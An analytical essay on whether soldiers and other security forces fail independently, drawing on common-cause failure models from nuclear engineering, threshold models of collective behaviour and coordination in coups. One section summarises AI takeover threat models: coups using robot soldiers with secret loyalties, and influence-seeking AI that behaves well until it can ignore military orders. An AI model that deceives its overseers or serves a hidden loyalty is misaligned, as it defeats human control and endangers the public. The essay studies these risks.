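# Do human security forces fail independently of one another?

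## What does it mean to say that soldiers fail independently, and who says it?

A security force is a body of armed people or machines that carries out a state's orders, such as an army, a police service, a militia or a fleet of armed drones run by software. Governments rely on these forces to defend borders and keep order, and some rely on them to stay in office. Every security force sometimes fails. Soldiers shoot the wrong people, ignore orders, run away, or carry out orders that nobody should have given. According to one argument, familiar from debates about autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence, human forces fail piecemeal because people differ, whereas machines running the same software fail all at once. If so, a state that replaces its soldiers with such machines loses an unplanned safeguard against its whole force failing together.

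Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, granted in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that people err in war and that a single error can kill many. But Scharre argued that two people in the same situation may reach quite different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers across a battlefield will hardly ever make the same mistake in the same way. Human variety, Scharre wrote, "poses an inherent resilience against mass failures". A software flaw, by contrast, is probably present in every identical system. A military therefore has to consider the damage that all its weapons of one type could do together, even if each errs less often than a human would. Scharre also described an example of such a shared failure, though for another purpose. When eight F-22 fighter jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to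 the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down.

Scharre wrote about weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and was worried about what the Pentagon calls an unintended engagement, in which force damages people or things the operators did not mean to target. Scharre left legal and moral questions aside, assumed that the weapons could be lawful in at least some settings, and judged failure by what the operator intended. The analysis does not cover soldiers who change sides.

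Soldiers' failures of loyalty are less likely to be independent than their mistakes. A gunner who refuses to fire has understood the order, while one who misreads a radar screen is still trying to do what the commander wants. The causes of a misreading are mostly local, such as the particular screen, the weather or fatigue, but many causes of a refusal are shared. Every gunner in the army knows whether wages have arrived and whether the government looks likely to last the month. Gunners also watch one another, so news of one refusal may well lead to another, whereas a misreading in one valley seldom causes one in the next.

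Soldiers can also refuse together without having the same reason, whereas the thousands Scharre describes would all have to make exactly the same mistake. If a thousand conscripts stay in barracks, some out of fear, some out of faith and some out of worry about a cousin in the crowd, the ruler is still short of a thousand conscripts. Their different motives don't protect the ruler if something leads them all to refuse on the same day.

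### Failure by whose standard?

So it matters which kind of failure we mean and who is judging it. The table lists four kinds of failure. A "unit" here is whatever part of the force we choose to count, such as a soldier, a battalion or a drone.

| Kind of failure | What the unit does | By the ruler's standard | By the public's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Tries to follow orders and hits the wrong target | Failure | Failure |
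| Refusal | Understands an order and does not carry it out | Failure | Depends on the order |
| Collapse | Stops functioning as its members flee, surrender or go home | Failure | Failure if the force was protecting people, perhaps a relief if it was oppressing them |
| Obedience to a criminal order | Does as it is told, and kills civilians | Success | Failure |

Scharre judges failure against the operator's intention. This works well for error, but it doesn't count criminal obedience as failure, since a weapon that fires into a peaceful crowd on command is doing what its operator intended. Scharre acknowledges that people commit deliberate atrocities as well as blunders, but atrocities are not the risk he sets out to measure in the report.

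Soldiers refuse in several ways, which political scientists have not always distinguished. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) sorts them by what the soldiers do next. Deserters go absent to avoid danger. Mutineers normally stay in the force and confront their superiors with demands, often about pay. Defectors leave the state's military and join the opposition in open rebellion. Coup plotters target the centre of power, and often want to keep the army's structure and their own ranks intact.

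These distinctions matter for independence because a soldier can desert alone, but a mutiny takes coordination. Soldiers in the same mutiny therefore cannot fail independently of one another, although mutinies in two distant garrisons might be independent. The unit of analysis matters too. When most of a battalion deserts, an observer can count many individual desertions or the collapse of one battalion.

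Some refusals benefit the public. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Doctrine required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack to higher headquarters. He reported a malfunction instead, because he judged that a first strike of only five missiles made no sense. He was right, as satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov had failed to do his job by the letter of the doctrine, but Scharre tells the story as one in which a human being may have saved humanity.

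At least one AI company, Anthropic, wants its models to be able to fail in this way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic tries to train into its Claude models, compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". It says Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, treats this as the document's most striking feature, because we normally reserve conscientious objection for beings with genuine moral commitments. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but the company also has specialised models that do not fully fit it.

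### Three police stations

Suppose a city has three police stations, at the harbour, in the market and on the hill. One evening the ruler orders the officers at all three to clear a square full of protesters.

The stations fail independently if one station's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Suppose the harbour captain keeps the officers indoors because of a private quarrel with the interior minister. Someone who learns this has no reason to think the market or hill station is more or less likely to fail.

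A common cause is one event or feature that makes many units fail without any of them influencing another. Suppose the treasury hasn't paid the police for three months, and officers at all three stations go home without communicating with one another.

Contagion is failure that spreads because units see others fail or expect them to. This time wages are up to date, but the harbour captain still has that quarrel and keeps the officers in. Officers at the market station hear about it on the radio, work out that they would face the crowd short-handed and take the blame afterwards, and stay in too. Those at the hill station would have gone out alongside the other two stations, but they won't go out alone. A false rumour about the harbour could have had the same effect, because officers at the other stations act on what they believe.

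By midnight, a ruler in the palace would see the same result from a common cause as from contagion, since all three stations would be without police. Statisticians would find a high correlation in both cases, meaning that the units tend to fail together. But the remedies differ. Back pay removes the common cause but does nothing about the harbour captain's quarrel or the radio, while silencing the radio leaves all three stations unpaid.

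Real crises mix common causes with contagion. Dworschak draws on earlier research to describe bandwagoning, in which soldiers who prefer not to fight on the losing side abandon a government once they expect it to fall. One example is East Germany in 1989, where the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to stay out of the uprisings spurred large-scale defections. Anyone in the East German forces could see that decision, and to that extent it was a common cause. But soldiers may also conclude that a government is losing because they see other soldiers abandon it, which is contagion.

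A government that fears a coup may split its forces into organisations with separate commands, so that it can send loyal ones against one that turns. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. The government is in effect relying on independence, because the practice works only if the organisations do not all turn together.

The public also doesn't always want its police to fail independently. If the ruler has ordered a massacre in the square, one obedient station may be enough to carry it out, so the people there are safest if all three refuse. But if an armed gang is attacking the square, they want at least one station to respond even if the other two can't or won't.

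### Why calm years are poor evidence

Soldiers can appear to fail independently for years and then fail together. Everyday lapses have causes such as drink, illness, debt or a bad sergeant, which affect different people on different days. A ministry that counted absences and refusals over a quiet decade might therefore find that they were nearly independent. But the count would not show whether this would hold on a day when wages stopped, the government looked insecure and soldiers were ordered to shoot their neighbours, because it would include no such days.

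Scharre defines a common-mode failure, a problem familiar to engineers, as a single event that causes several seemingly independent systems to fail. One example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which had thirteen backup generators. On a normal day, an engineer could infer little about the other twelve from one generator's breakdown. But many of them stood on low ground behind the same 30-foot flood walls. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's grid power and sent in waves of more than 40 feet, and twelve of the thirteen generators failed. Having many generators had protected the plant against worn parts but gave it very little protection against flooding.

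Soldiers in one army may differ in temper, religion, home region and politics but still share a paymaster, a chain of command and sources of news. Their differences protect the force only against causes of failure to which those differences are relevant.

Scharre's own material includes a shared habit of this kind, and it concerns error, where the argument from human variety should be strongest. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed its crew. The computer had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the system that should have identified it as friendly had failed, and the human operator accepted the computer's classification and approved the shot. An Army investigation later criticised a culture among Patriot crews of "trusting the system without question". That habit does no harm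 while the system is right, so it can go unnoticed that the crews share it. The case shows how training can give people who differ in most respects the same weak point, but it is limited evidence. It was one shot by one battery, and when a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 nine days later, the causes were largely different.

In quiet times, contagion is even harder to detect, because an officer who would refuse an order only after others had refused it behaves just like one who would never refuse.

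### What hangs on the answer

The political stakes are clearest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought of how a few people might use advanced AI to seize a state. It begins by arguing that even dictators need soldiers to supply force, civil servants to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse, and Forethought regards people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as "a crucial check on power" throughout history. Anyone staging a coup today must persuade soldiers to cooperate. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

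Advanced AI would make it technically possible to replace all these people with systems loyal to one person. Forethought does not think this would happen by default, and expects considerable pressure for military AI to obey the law. But it describes ways this pressure could fail. In one scenario, a government rushes robot soldiers into service during a confrontation with a rival. Their makers have trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, so in some circumstances they will obey an illegal order. Someone could also build in a secret loyalty, or hack the machines. The whole army would not have to consist of robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

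If one AI developer's systems design most of a country's military machines and reuse the same techniques and code, a few vulnerabilities could be enough to compromise most of those machines. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The argument requires that human soldiers be able to refuse, but not that they refuse independently of one another. The remark about soldiers expecting loyalty from other soldiers suggests that they do not refuse independently.

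Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described the opposite danger six years earlier, that machines might stop obeying anybody. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the premise that developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence for its own ends would perform well too, because good behaviour is a sensible way to gain influence. Such systems would make themselves useful for as long as this served their ends. Eventually society would depend on them so heavily that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure".

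The trigger would probably be a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some other period of weakness. A few automated systems fail in response to a local shock. Their failure makes the disturbance worse, which puts more systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and those systems fail too. In the terms used for the police stations, this is partly a common-cause failure, because many systems have the same incentive to stop cooperating at the same moment, and partly a spreading failure, because each breakdown makes the next more likely.

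The disobedient army appears in a separate scenario without any overt catastrophe. Military leaders issue an order and find that the machines ignore it. When they try to respond, they run into the same problem. Some readers took the essay to be about social influence. Christiano explained in the comments that control of the military was a central example of the influence he meant, and he stood by the line about the ignored order as basically accurate.

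In *What failure looks like*, Christiano includes people in the cascade. He writes that fear and the breakdown of ordinary incentives would probably cause widespread human failures alongside the mechanical ones, because "many things start breaking as you move off distribution, not just ML [machine learning]". Moving off distribution means leaving the range of conditions for which a system, or a soldier, has trained.

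## How can independent and shared failure be told apart in numbers?

Suppose an army has 100 battalions, and each has a 5% chance of refusing its orders in a serious crisis. On average, five battalions will refuse per crisis, whether they refuse independently or all together. To tell these cases apart, we need the failure distribution, which is the probability that none, a few, half or all of the battalions refuse in the same crisis.

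If the battalions are independent, the number of refusals follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a run of coin tosses. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far results stray from their average, is the square root of Np(1 − p), where N is the number of battalions and p is each one's chance of refusing. Here that is the square root of 4.75, or about 2.2. In three crises out of four, between three and seven battalions refuse. Ten or more refuse in about one crisis in 35, and thirty or more in about one in a quadrillion, so a ruler who could hold the country with 71 battalions would face almost no risk of having too few.

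If the battalions always make the same choice, the average number of refusals is still five, but none refuse in 95 crises out of 100 and all refuse in the other five. The standard deviation rises to 21.8, and the ruler falls in one crisis out of twenty.

Real armies presumably fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure where with a correlation, written ρ (rho), which here runs from 0 for independence to 1 for all or none. Even with a correlation of 0.2, learning that one battalion has refused should raise the estimated chance that any other battalion will refuse from 5% to 24%.

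### Why a hundred battalions can vary like five

The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts, plus a term for every pair of parts that tend to move together. A hundred battalions make 9,900 pairs if we count each pair in both orders, and each contributes ρp(1 − p). Adding everything up gives:

Variance = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2 the second factor is 20.8, so the variance is 98.8 and the standard deviation about 9.9, more than four times what it was under independence. Dividing the number of battalions by the same factor gives the effective number of units:

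Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent battalions whose refusal rate would vary as much from crisis to crisis as that of the real, correlated ones. For a hundred battalions at ρ = 0.2, it is 4.8, so the ruler gets about as much safety from averaging as five independent battalions would provide.

Even a slight correlation matters because there are so many pairs of battalions. A correlation of ρ = 0.01, too small to notice by watching two battalions, cuts the effective number to about 50. Recruiting more battalions helps little, because the effective number approaches 1/ρ as N grows and never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.2, ten thousand battalions would still vary like five independent ones.

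The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn from a long list of observations. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on reading hazard statements from the European Chemicals Agency's web pages. They had 267 usable runs, but these covered only nine substances, and a model that misread a page once tended to misread it again. They therefore put their effective sample size between 9 and 267.

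That range determines whether the runs are evidence about shared failure. On the seven substances with several hazard statements, one model failed in 7 of 69 runs and another in 30 of 70. If failures were independent from run to run, both models should have failed together about three times, but they never did. With about seventy independent runs, that would happen by chance only about one time in twenty, which would be evidence that the two models have different weaknesses. But all the first model's failures came from one substance and all the second's from three. With only seven substances, the two sets would fail to overlap by chance four times out of seven. The same problem arises when a ministry counts a thousand refusals that came from only three mutinies.

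### The same correlation, very different disasters

An effective number of five describes how widely the count of refusals spreads around its average, but not the shape of the distribution. A ruler cares mostly about the end where many battalions refuse at once. In each of the three armies below, every battalion has a 5% chance of refusing, and refusals by any two battalions have a correlation of about 0.2.

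In the first army, each crisis sets a single probability of refusal for all hundred battalions, and each battalion then decides independently at that probability. Statisticians usually draw the probability from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and call the result a beta-binomial model. Two numbers, α and β, fix the curve. The average probability of refusal is α/(α + β) and the correlation between battalions is 1/(α + β + 1), so an average of 5% and a correlation of 0.2 require α = 0.2 and β = 3.8. With those values, the probability of refusal is very close to zero in most crises and much higher in a few.

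The second army suffers partial shocks. In about 21% of crises, a problem such as late wages affects every battalion, and each then has a 24% chance of refusing, independently of the rest. In the other crises, no battalion refuses.

The third army is sometimes hit by a total shock, an event that makes every battalion refuse. This happens in 1% of crises. In the other 99%, each battalion refuses independently, with a chance of about 4%.

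| Army | Correlation | Standard deviation | None refuses | 30 or more refuse | 90 or more refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent battalions | 0 | 2.2 | 0.6% | practically never | practically never |
| Shared mood (beta-binomial) | 0.20 | 9.9 | 51% | 4.0% | 0.003% |
| Partial shock | 0.20 | 9.9 | 79% | 2% | practically never |
| Total shock | 0.19 | 9.7 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| All or none | 1 | 21.8 | 95% | 5% | 5% |

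If the ruler falls once thirty battalions refuse, the shared-mood army is nearly as dangerous as one that acts as a single body, at 4% against 5%. If the ruler needs only a dozen loyal battalions to guard the palace, the shared-mood army is almost harmless, because ninety or more refuse in only about one crisis in 38,000 (last column). In the army with total shocks, every battalion refuses in one crisis out of a hundred. So a pairwise correlation, even if measured exactly, does not determine the probability of a general refusal.

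A correlation describes battalions only two at a time. In all three armies, learning of one refusal raises the estimated chance that the next battalion will refuse to 23% or 24%. The armies differ after a second refusal. In the army with partial shocks, the estimate for a third battalion stays at 24%, because the first refusal had already shown that the shock had come. In the shared-mood army it rises to 37%, because two refusals suggest a worse mood than one. In the army with total shocks it rises to 87%, because two refusals are unlikely without a shock. The chance of a general refusal depends on the third and later battalions, and the pairwise correlation contains no information about them.

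The table also works for the public's standard of failure, under which a battalion fails if it obeys an order to fire on a peaceful crowd. Suppose each battalion has a 5% chance of obeying. The column headed "None refuses" then gives the chance that no battalion obeys. If the battalions are independent, that chance is 0.6%, so a ruler who asks all hundred will almost certainly find at least one willing to shoot. If they all act as one, none will shoot in 95% of crises and all hundred will in the other 5%.

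It is hard to tell from past crises which of the armies a ruler has. An army with total shocks has an 82% chance of getting through twenty crises without one. In those crises, each battalion would have about a 4% chance of refusing, uncorrelated with the others, and a statistician would reasonably report that they were independent. The statistician would need a record of about 300 crises to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one total shock.

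### How reliability engineers count shared failures

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how often a reactor's spare pumps, valves and generators will fail from a common cause. Their simplest model is the same as the model of the army with total shocks.

The beta-factor model comes from the engineer Karl Fleming, who divided the failure rate of each component in a redundant group into independent failures and failures caused by events that disable the whole group. The beta factor is the second part as a share of the total. (It is unrelated to the β of the beta distribution.) For the battalions, a beta factor of 0.2 means that a fifth of each one's 5% chance of refusing, or one percentage point, comes from events that make all hundred refuse. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) describes the model as still the default in industrial safety standards.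 It gives typical beta factors of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance.

Tunctürk and colleagues apply the same split to AI models that vote on an answer. If the best model's failures all come from causes it shares with the others, then by their formula the vote cannot be more reliable than that model alone. The beta factor is useful here because it expresses a vague worry about shared training data as a number that an assessor can vary.

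Its weakness is that a shared event always makes every unit fail. The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin had published a more general model in 1967. With two battalions, one kind of shock strikes only the first, another only the second, and a third strikes both, each arriving at random at its own steady rate. A battalion lasts until the first shock that reaches it. With three battalions there are seven kinds of shock, one for each battalion, one for each pair, and one for all three. With N battalions there are 2^N − 1. For a hundred battalions that number has 31 digits, so anyone who uses the model has to assume that most of those shocks never happen or that many share the same rate.

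Models that assign the same shared failure rate to every pair of components can still differ greatly in how many components they predict will fail together, depending on their other assumptions. Lagos and Ávila compared six simplified versions of the Marshall-Olkin model, all set to the same pairwise beta factor, which is the share of one component's failure rate that comes from events that also make a given other component fail. In systems of thirty components with a pairwise factor of 20%, the average number that failed in the first failure event ranged from 1.24 to 6.0, depending on the version.

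The lethal-shock model has the smallest average batch of failures but the worst disasters. Its components mostly fail singly, but about one first failure in 121 disables all thirty. The binomial failure rate model has the largest average batch, because each shock gives every component a 20% chance of failing. A typical shock disables six components, and the chance that one disables all thirty is less than one in a billion billion. A general who had watched both systems for a year would almost certainly mistake the binomial system for the more dangerous one.

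Engineers who want to estimate how often components fail together from records, without choosing a shock model in advance, usually count how many failed in each incident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out methods for this in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (NUREG/CR-4780), a two-volume guide from 1988 and 1989, and in a later guide, NUREG/CR-5485. The two main methods are the multiple-Greek-letter model and the alpha-factor model.

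Suppose a garrison of four battalions has had 100 episodes of refusal. One battalion refused in 95 episodes, two refused in 3, three refused in 1, and all four refused in 1. Each alpha factor is the share of episodes in which a given number of battalions refused, so the factors for one to four battalions are 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01.

The multiple-Greek-letter model estimates how likely it is that a battalion which has refused did so alongside others. The 100 episodes contain 108 refusals by individual battalions. Thirteen of those happened alongside at least one other, so the first letter, beta, is 12%. Seven of the 13 were in episodes where at least three battalions refused, so gamma is 54%. Four of the seven were in the one episode where all four refused, so delta is 57%. Multiplying the three gives 3.7%, the chance that a battalion which has refused was part of a general refusal. The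 alpha factor for a general refusal is only 1%, because it is a share of episodes rather than of refusals by individual battalions. Confusing the two figures would produce an error of almost a factor of four.

*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that the alpha-factor model has the practical advantage of separating a component's total failure rate, which engineers usually know a good deal about, from the pattern of shared failures, which they usually know very little about. Armies are probably in the same position, because their courts-martial and pay books record thousands of absences, while a mass refusal to obey may happen once in a century.

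Even the nuclear industry is short of evidence. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report 405 common-cause events in American commercial nuclear plants between 1997 and 2020. They list only 69, about one in six, as complete, meaning the whole group failed. Shared failures in this record are therefore usually partial, which counts against using the plain beta factor to describe them. I would be cautious about applying the one-in-six figure to armies, because a group of safety pumps may have two or three members and an army has hundreds of battalions.

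The number of events also fell steeply, from about 33 a year at the start of the period to about three a year at the end. Ma and colleagues count this decline among the biggest problems for future estimates, because as plants become safer, they produce less data to estimate from.

### What battalions have in common

Engineers have to decide which components belong in one group before they can estimate any of these numbers. NRC staff describe such a group as components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Engineers call these similarities coupling factors. A coupling factor lets one cause affect many components but does not itself make them fail. For example, the same fitter might install the same wrong gasket in four pumps.

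Armies have close equivalents. The counterpart of a shared pump design is that battalions may draw recruits from the same districts and instructors from the same academy. The pay office and supply depot roughly correspond to a maintenance crew, and a month without wages resembles a missed service across the whole plant. Battalions in one garrison town share a location, and so are exposed to the same rumours and epidemics and have families in the same crowd. A common commander resembles a common operating procedure, since one bad order can reach everybody in an hour. Pumps have no close equivalent to the news, from which every battalion can learn on the same evening that the ruler's foreign patron has withdrawn support.

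To use such a list, an analyst has to estimate how many battalions each cause would affect. Ma and colleagues describe an extension of the alpha-factor model that does the same for components, using five groups of causes: faults inside the component, design, environment, human action and everything else. Among pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of all failures to start disabled both pumps, compared with 3.5% of those with environmental causes. The overall figure is an average of the figures for each cause, weighted by how often that cause occurs.

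That weighting shows how far a record from calm years can mislead. Suppose that in such years 98% of refusals have personal causes, and one in a thousand of those spreads beyond a single battalion. The other 2% concern pay, and half of those involve several battalions. Overall, about 1.1% of refusals are shared. Then the treasury runs dry and pay accounts for 60% of refusals. The share that involves several battalions jumps to 30%, although pay disputes are no more contagious and soldiers no more alike than before. Only the mix of causes has changed. (The percentages are invented, but any large gap between the two kinds of cause would have a similar effect.)

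### Shocks to a battalion, a corps and the whole force

Most coupling factors affect more than one battalion but not the whole army. A model with three levels of shock captures this and can be worked out by hand. In this model, the hundred battalions are divided into ten corps of ten. In any crisis there is a 1% chance of a shock that makes the entire force refuse, such as an empty treasury. Each corps separately has a 2% chance of a shock that makes all its battalions refuse, perhaps because its commander changes sides. Each battalion also has a 2.08% chance of refusing for reasons of its own. A battalion obeys only if it escapes all three, and 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.9792 is 0.95, so its chance of refusing is 5%, as before.

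If one battalion has refused, the estimated chance of refusal now rises from 5% to 60% for another battalion in the same corps, and to 23% for a battalion in another corps. The effective number of battalions is 4.3, close to the 5.0 of the army with only total shocks, but the ruler would experience the two armies quite differently. With total shocks alone, an entire corps refuses in about one crisis out of a hundred. With three levels, at least one corps refuses in 19 crises out of a hundred, and in 18 of those the rest of the army is still available to deal with it.

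Now the ruler counterbalances by splitting the army into ten organisations that share nothing, each with its own paymaster, recruits, commander and source of news. In the model, the single shock that struck everyone at once becomes ten separate shocks, each with the same 1% chance. A battalion's chance of refusing stays at 5%. The chance that all hundred refuse in the same crisis drops from 1% to almost zero, but the chance that at least one corps refuses rises from 19% to 26%, because any of ten treasuries can now run out of money.

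In this model, counterbalancing replaces a rare loss of the whole force with more frequent losses of part of it. Many rulers would accept that. It is worse for a crowd that depends on all hundred battalions refusing to shoot, since the force-wide shock was the only realistic way for that to happen. The ruler also benefits only to the extent that the organisations are really separate. If half of the 1% risk came from an empty treasury, and the ten organisations have separate commanders but share one treasury, a 0.5% chance of losing the whole force remains.

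The percentages for corps and force are made up, and engineers would struggle to supply real ones even for pumps. Ma and colleagues explain that the NRC's database counts shared failures within a single reactor. Engineers believe that equipment is usually less tightly coupled across two reactors on one site than within either of them, so the single-reactor figures would probably overstate the risk of a shared failure across both. Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains the database, planned a limited study of diesel generators, pumps and strainers to check this.

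### Where the engineers' models stop fitting

Shock models in the Marshall-Olkin family assume that shocks arrive at a constant rate, so a component that has run for ten years is no more likely to fail tomorrow than one that has run for ten days. That assumption is acceptable for some equipment but very doubtful for soldiers, who are surely more likely to refuse orders in the fourth month without pay than in the first. An analyst can let the rates rise as a crisis goes on, but needs data on how fast they rise, and no army has been through enough such crises to provide that data.

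The six versions that Lagos and Ávila compared also treat components as interchangeable. Components fail at random, and none recovers until it is repaired. Army units are less uniform, and a ruler would much rather lose a battalion of conscripts than a presidential guard on double pay. A battalion that refuses orders may also return to duty within days, once it is paid.

Timing also complicates the measurement. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) criticises an existing use of the alpha-factor model for treating all failures from a shared cause as simultaneous, when real ones may be staggered. It proposes a shock model that allows the failures to occur over time. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, observe that such delays have helped reactors cope with shared hardware faults, although identical software can fail everywhere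 at once. Delay helps a ruler in the same way. If an unpaid army would take three weeks to dissolve, the finance minister can use that time to find a loan.

The largest difference between pumps and soldiers is that soldiers may refuse orders because they hear that others have refused. Some engineering models do let one failure strain the remaining parts, as when three pumps must carry the load of four, but Lagos and Ávila left those models out of their comparison. In a shock model, news of a refusal changes an observer's estimate of what the next battalion will do, but not that battalion's decision. A statistician who fits a shock model to an army that followed one captain's refusal will therefore record a force-wide shock that never happened.

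## Why can a few refusals bring down a whole force?

Shock models leave out the soldier who refuses because others already have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Granovetter modeled that kind of decision. He wrote mostly about riots but meant the model for any choice between two options whose advantages and drawbacks depend on how many others choose each, such as whether to join a strike or walk out of a boring lecture.

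Each person in the model has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. A soldier's threshold for refusing an order combines everything that affects the choice, such as fear of a court martial, sympathy with the crowd and loyalty to the sergeant. A soldier who is furious but timid can therefore have the same threshold as one who is only mildly annoyed but very brave. Refusing usually gets safer as more soldiers do it, because a government can punish one mutineer far more easily than a thousand.

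Suppose a regiment of 100 soldiers receives an order to clear a square. One soldier has a threshold of 0 and will refuse even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1 and will refuse once one other soldier has. Another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The soldier with threshold 0 refuses, so the soldier with threshold 1 refuses too. Those two refusals are enough for the soldier with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have refused.

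If we replace the soldier whose threshold is 1 with one whose threshold is 2, the first soldier still refuses. But a single refusal is no longer enough to make anyone else refuse, so the other ninety-nine soldiers carry out the order.

The regiment's average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, too small a change for a morale survey to detect. A general who investigated afterwards would probably conclude that the whole regiment was bad in the first case and that only one soldier was in the second. Granovetter warns against inferring what a group's members were like from what the group did.

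The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let F(x) be the share of soldiers whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has refused so far, a share F(r) will have refused one step later. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already refused.

### Independent soldiers, correlated refusals

No real regiment has exactly one soldier at each threshold, so Granovetter also considered groups of 100 drawn at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. About 37% of such groups contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody acts. Another 14% contain exactly one person with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1, so only one person acts. At least thirty people act in about 13% of groups, and all hundred act in about 2.7% (the exact figure is 101^99/100^100).

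If these groups are regiments, their soldiers' refusals are strongly correlated even though each soldier's threshold is drawn independently at random. No shock has hit any regiment, and all of them have the same pay and grievances on average.

Variety among soldiers can even make a general refusal more likely. Granovetter calculated what happens when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If every soldier had a threshold of exactly 25, nobody would go first and the regiment would obey. With a standard deviation of 12, about four of the hundred soldiers refuse, but with 12.5 they all do. The jump comes at about 12.2, where there are just enough soldiers with low thresholds to set off those nearer the average. If the thresholds are spread much more widely, the number of refusals falls back towards half the regiment, because more and more soldiers would never refuse.

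Scharre's point that people differ is a fair reason to expect their mistakes to be scattered, but not their refusals. A chain of refusals needs people who differ, because some must be willing to refuse first and others only after someone else has.

Soldiers also care more about what their friends do than about what strangers do. Suppose 48 of 100 soldiers have refused, and a soldier with a threshold of 50% has not. The soldier has 20 friends in the regiment, of whom 15 have refused, and counts each friend twice. The soldier therefore counts 63 refusals out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in. Friendship does not always help a refusal spread, though. When Granovetter's colleagues simulated friendships in the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was that only one person acted. In the altered group, where one person acts even without friendships, adding them seldom raised the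 total above five or ten.

### Why collapse comes as a surprise

The economist Timur Kuran explained why a government and its subjects may not know that a chain like this is ready to start. People who fear their government often pretend to support it. Pretending causes them psychological strain, while opposing the government openly puts them at risk of punishment, a risk that falls as the opposition grows. Kuran calls the level of opposition at which pretending becomes harder to bear than that risk a person's revolutionary threshold.

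Helbing's *Mentos Regimes*, a student thesis at the University of Chicago, illustrates this with a society of ten people. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must openly oppose the government before that person will too. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, so an observer sees one dissident and nine apparent supporters year after year. Then one of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a bad encounter with the government, which lowers that person's threshold to 1. Soon nine people are in open opposition.

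Some of the nine may like the government. In a fast-moving revolution, people may fear being among its last supporters more than they dislike betraying it. So the crowd at the end can make the government look more hated than it was, much as the earlier silence hid how much people hated it.

Kuran used this account to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised both the participants and the governments that fell. People had hidden their dislike of communist rule and so misled one another about the chances of an uprising. Soldiers surely have even stronger reasons to hide such feelings, since they may face a court martial for complaining, while a civilian may lose a job. The ruler is then misled too, because official reports describe the loyalty that soldiers profess.

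If this is right, governments that are best at silencing people should face fewer but larger outbreaks. Helbing found some support for fewer outbreaks. Across 2,226 country-years of authoritarian rule, the most authoritarian states had fewer protests per head, although a state's democracy score alone explained only about 5% of the variation. The only support for larger outbreaks comes from a computer simulation of citizens and security agents, in which tighter control of information led to rarer but faster and larger uprisings.

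### Choosing the side that will win

In Granovetter's model, people respond to what others have already done, but during a coup an officer may have to choose a side before anyone else has visibly chosen one. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player does best by choosing what most others choose.

Suppose a captain must either join a coup or defend the ruler. The captain loses 10 points for ending up on the losing side, through prison or worse, and gains 1 point for being on the side they privately prefer. If p is the coup's chance of success, a captain who dislikes the ruler expects 1 − 10(1 − p) from joining and −10p from staying loyal, so joining is better once p is above 45%. For a captain who likes the ruler, the threshold is 55%. Officers who like the ruler and officers who don't will therefore make the same choice unless p is between 45% and 55%.

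The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most coups work like this. Singh spent a year in Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983, interviewing people who had fought on both sides. Singh found that officers mainly wanted to end up on the winning side, to protect themselves and their troops and to avoid soldiers killing one another. They therefore chose a side based more on what they expected other officers to do than on which side they preferred. This differs from how people often picture a coup, as a battle that the stronger force wins or an election in which officers back the side they prefer.

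This explains why plotters are so keen to seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact". The announcement works even on officers who don't believe it, as long as they suspect that other officers will believe it or will expect everyone else to.

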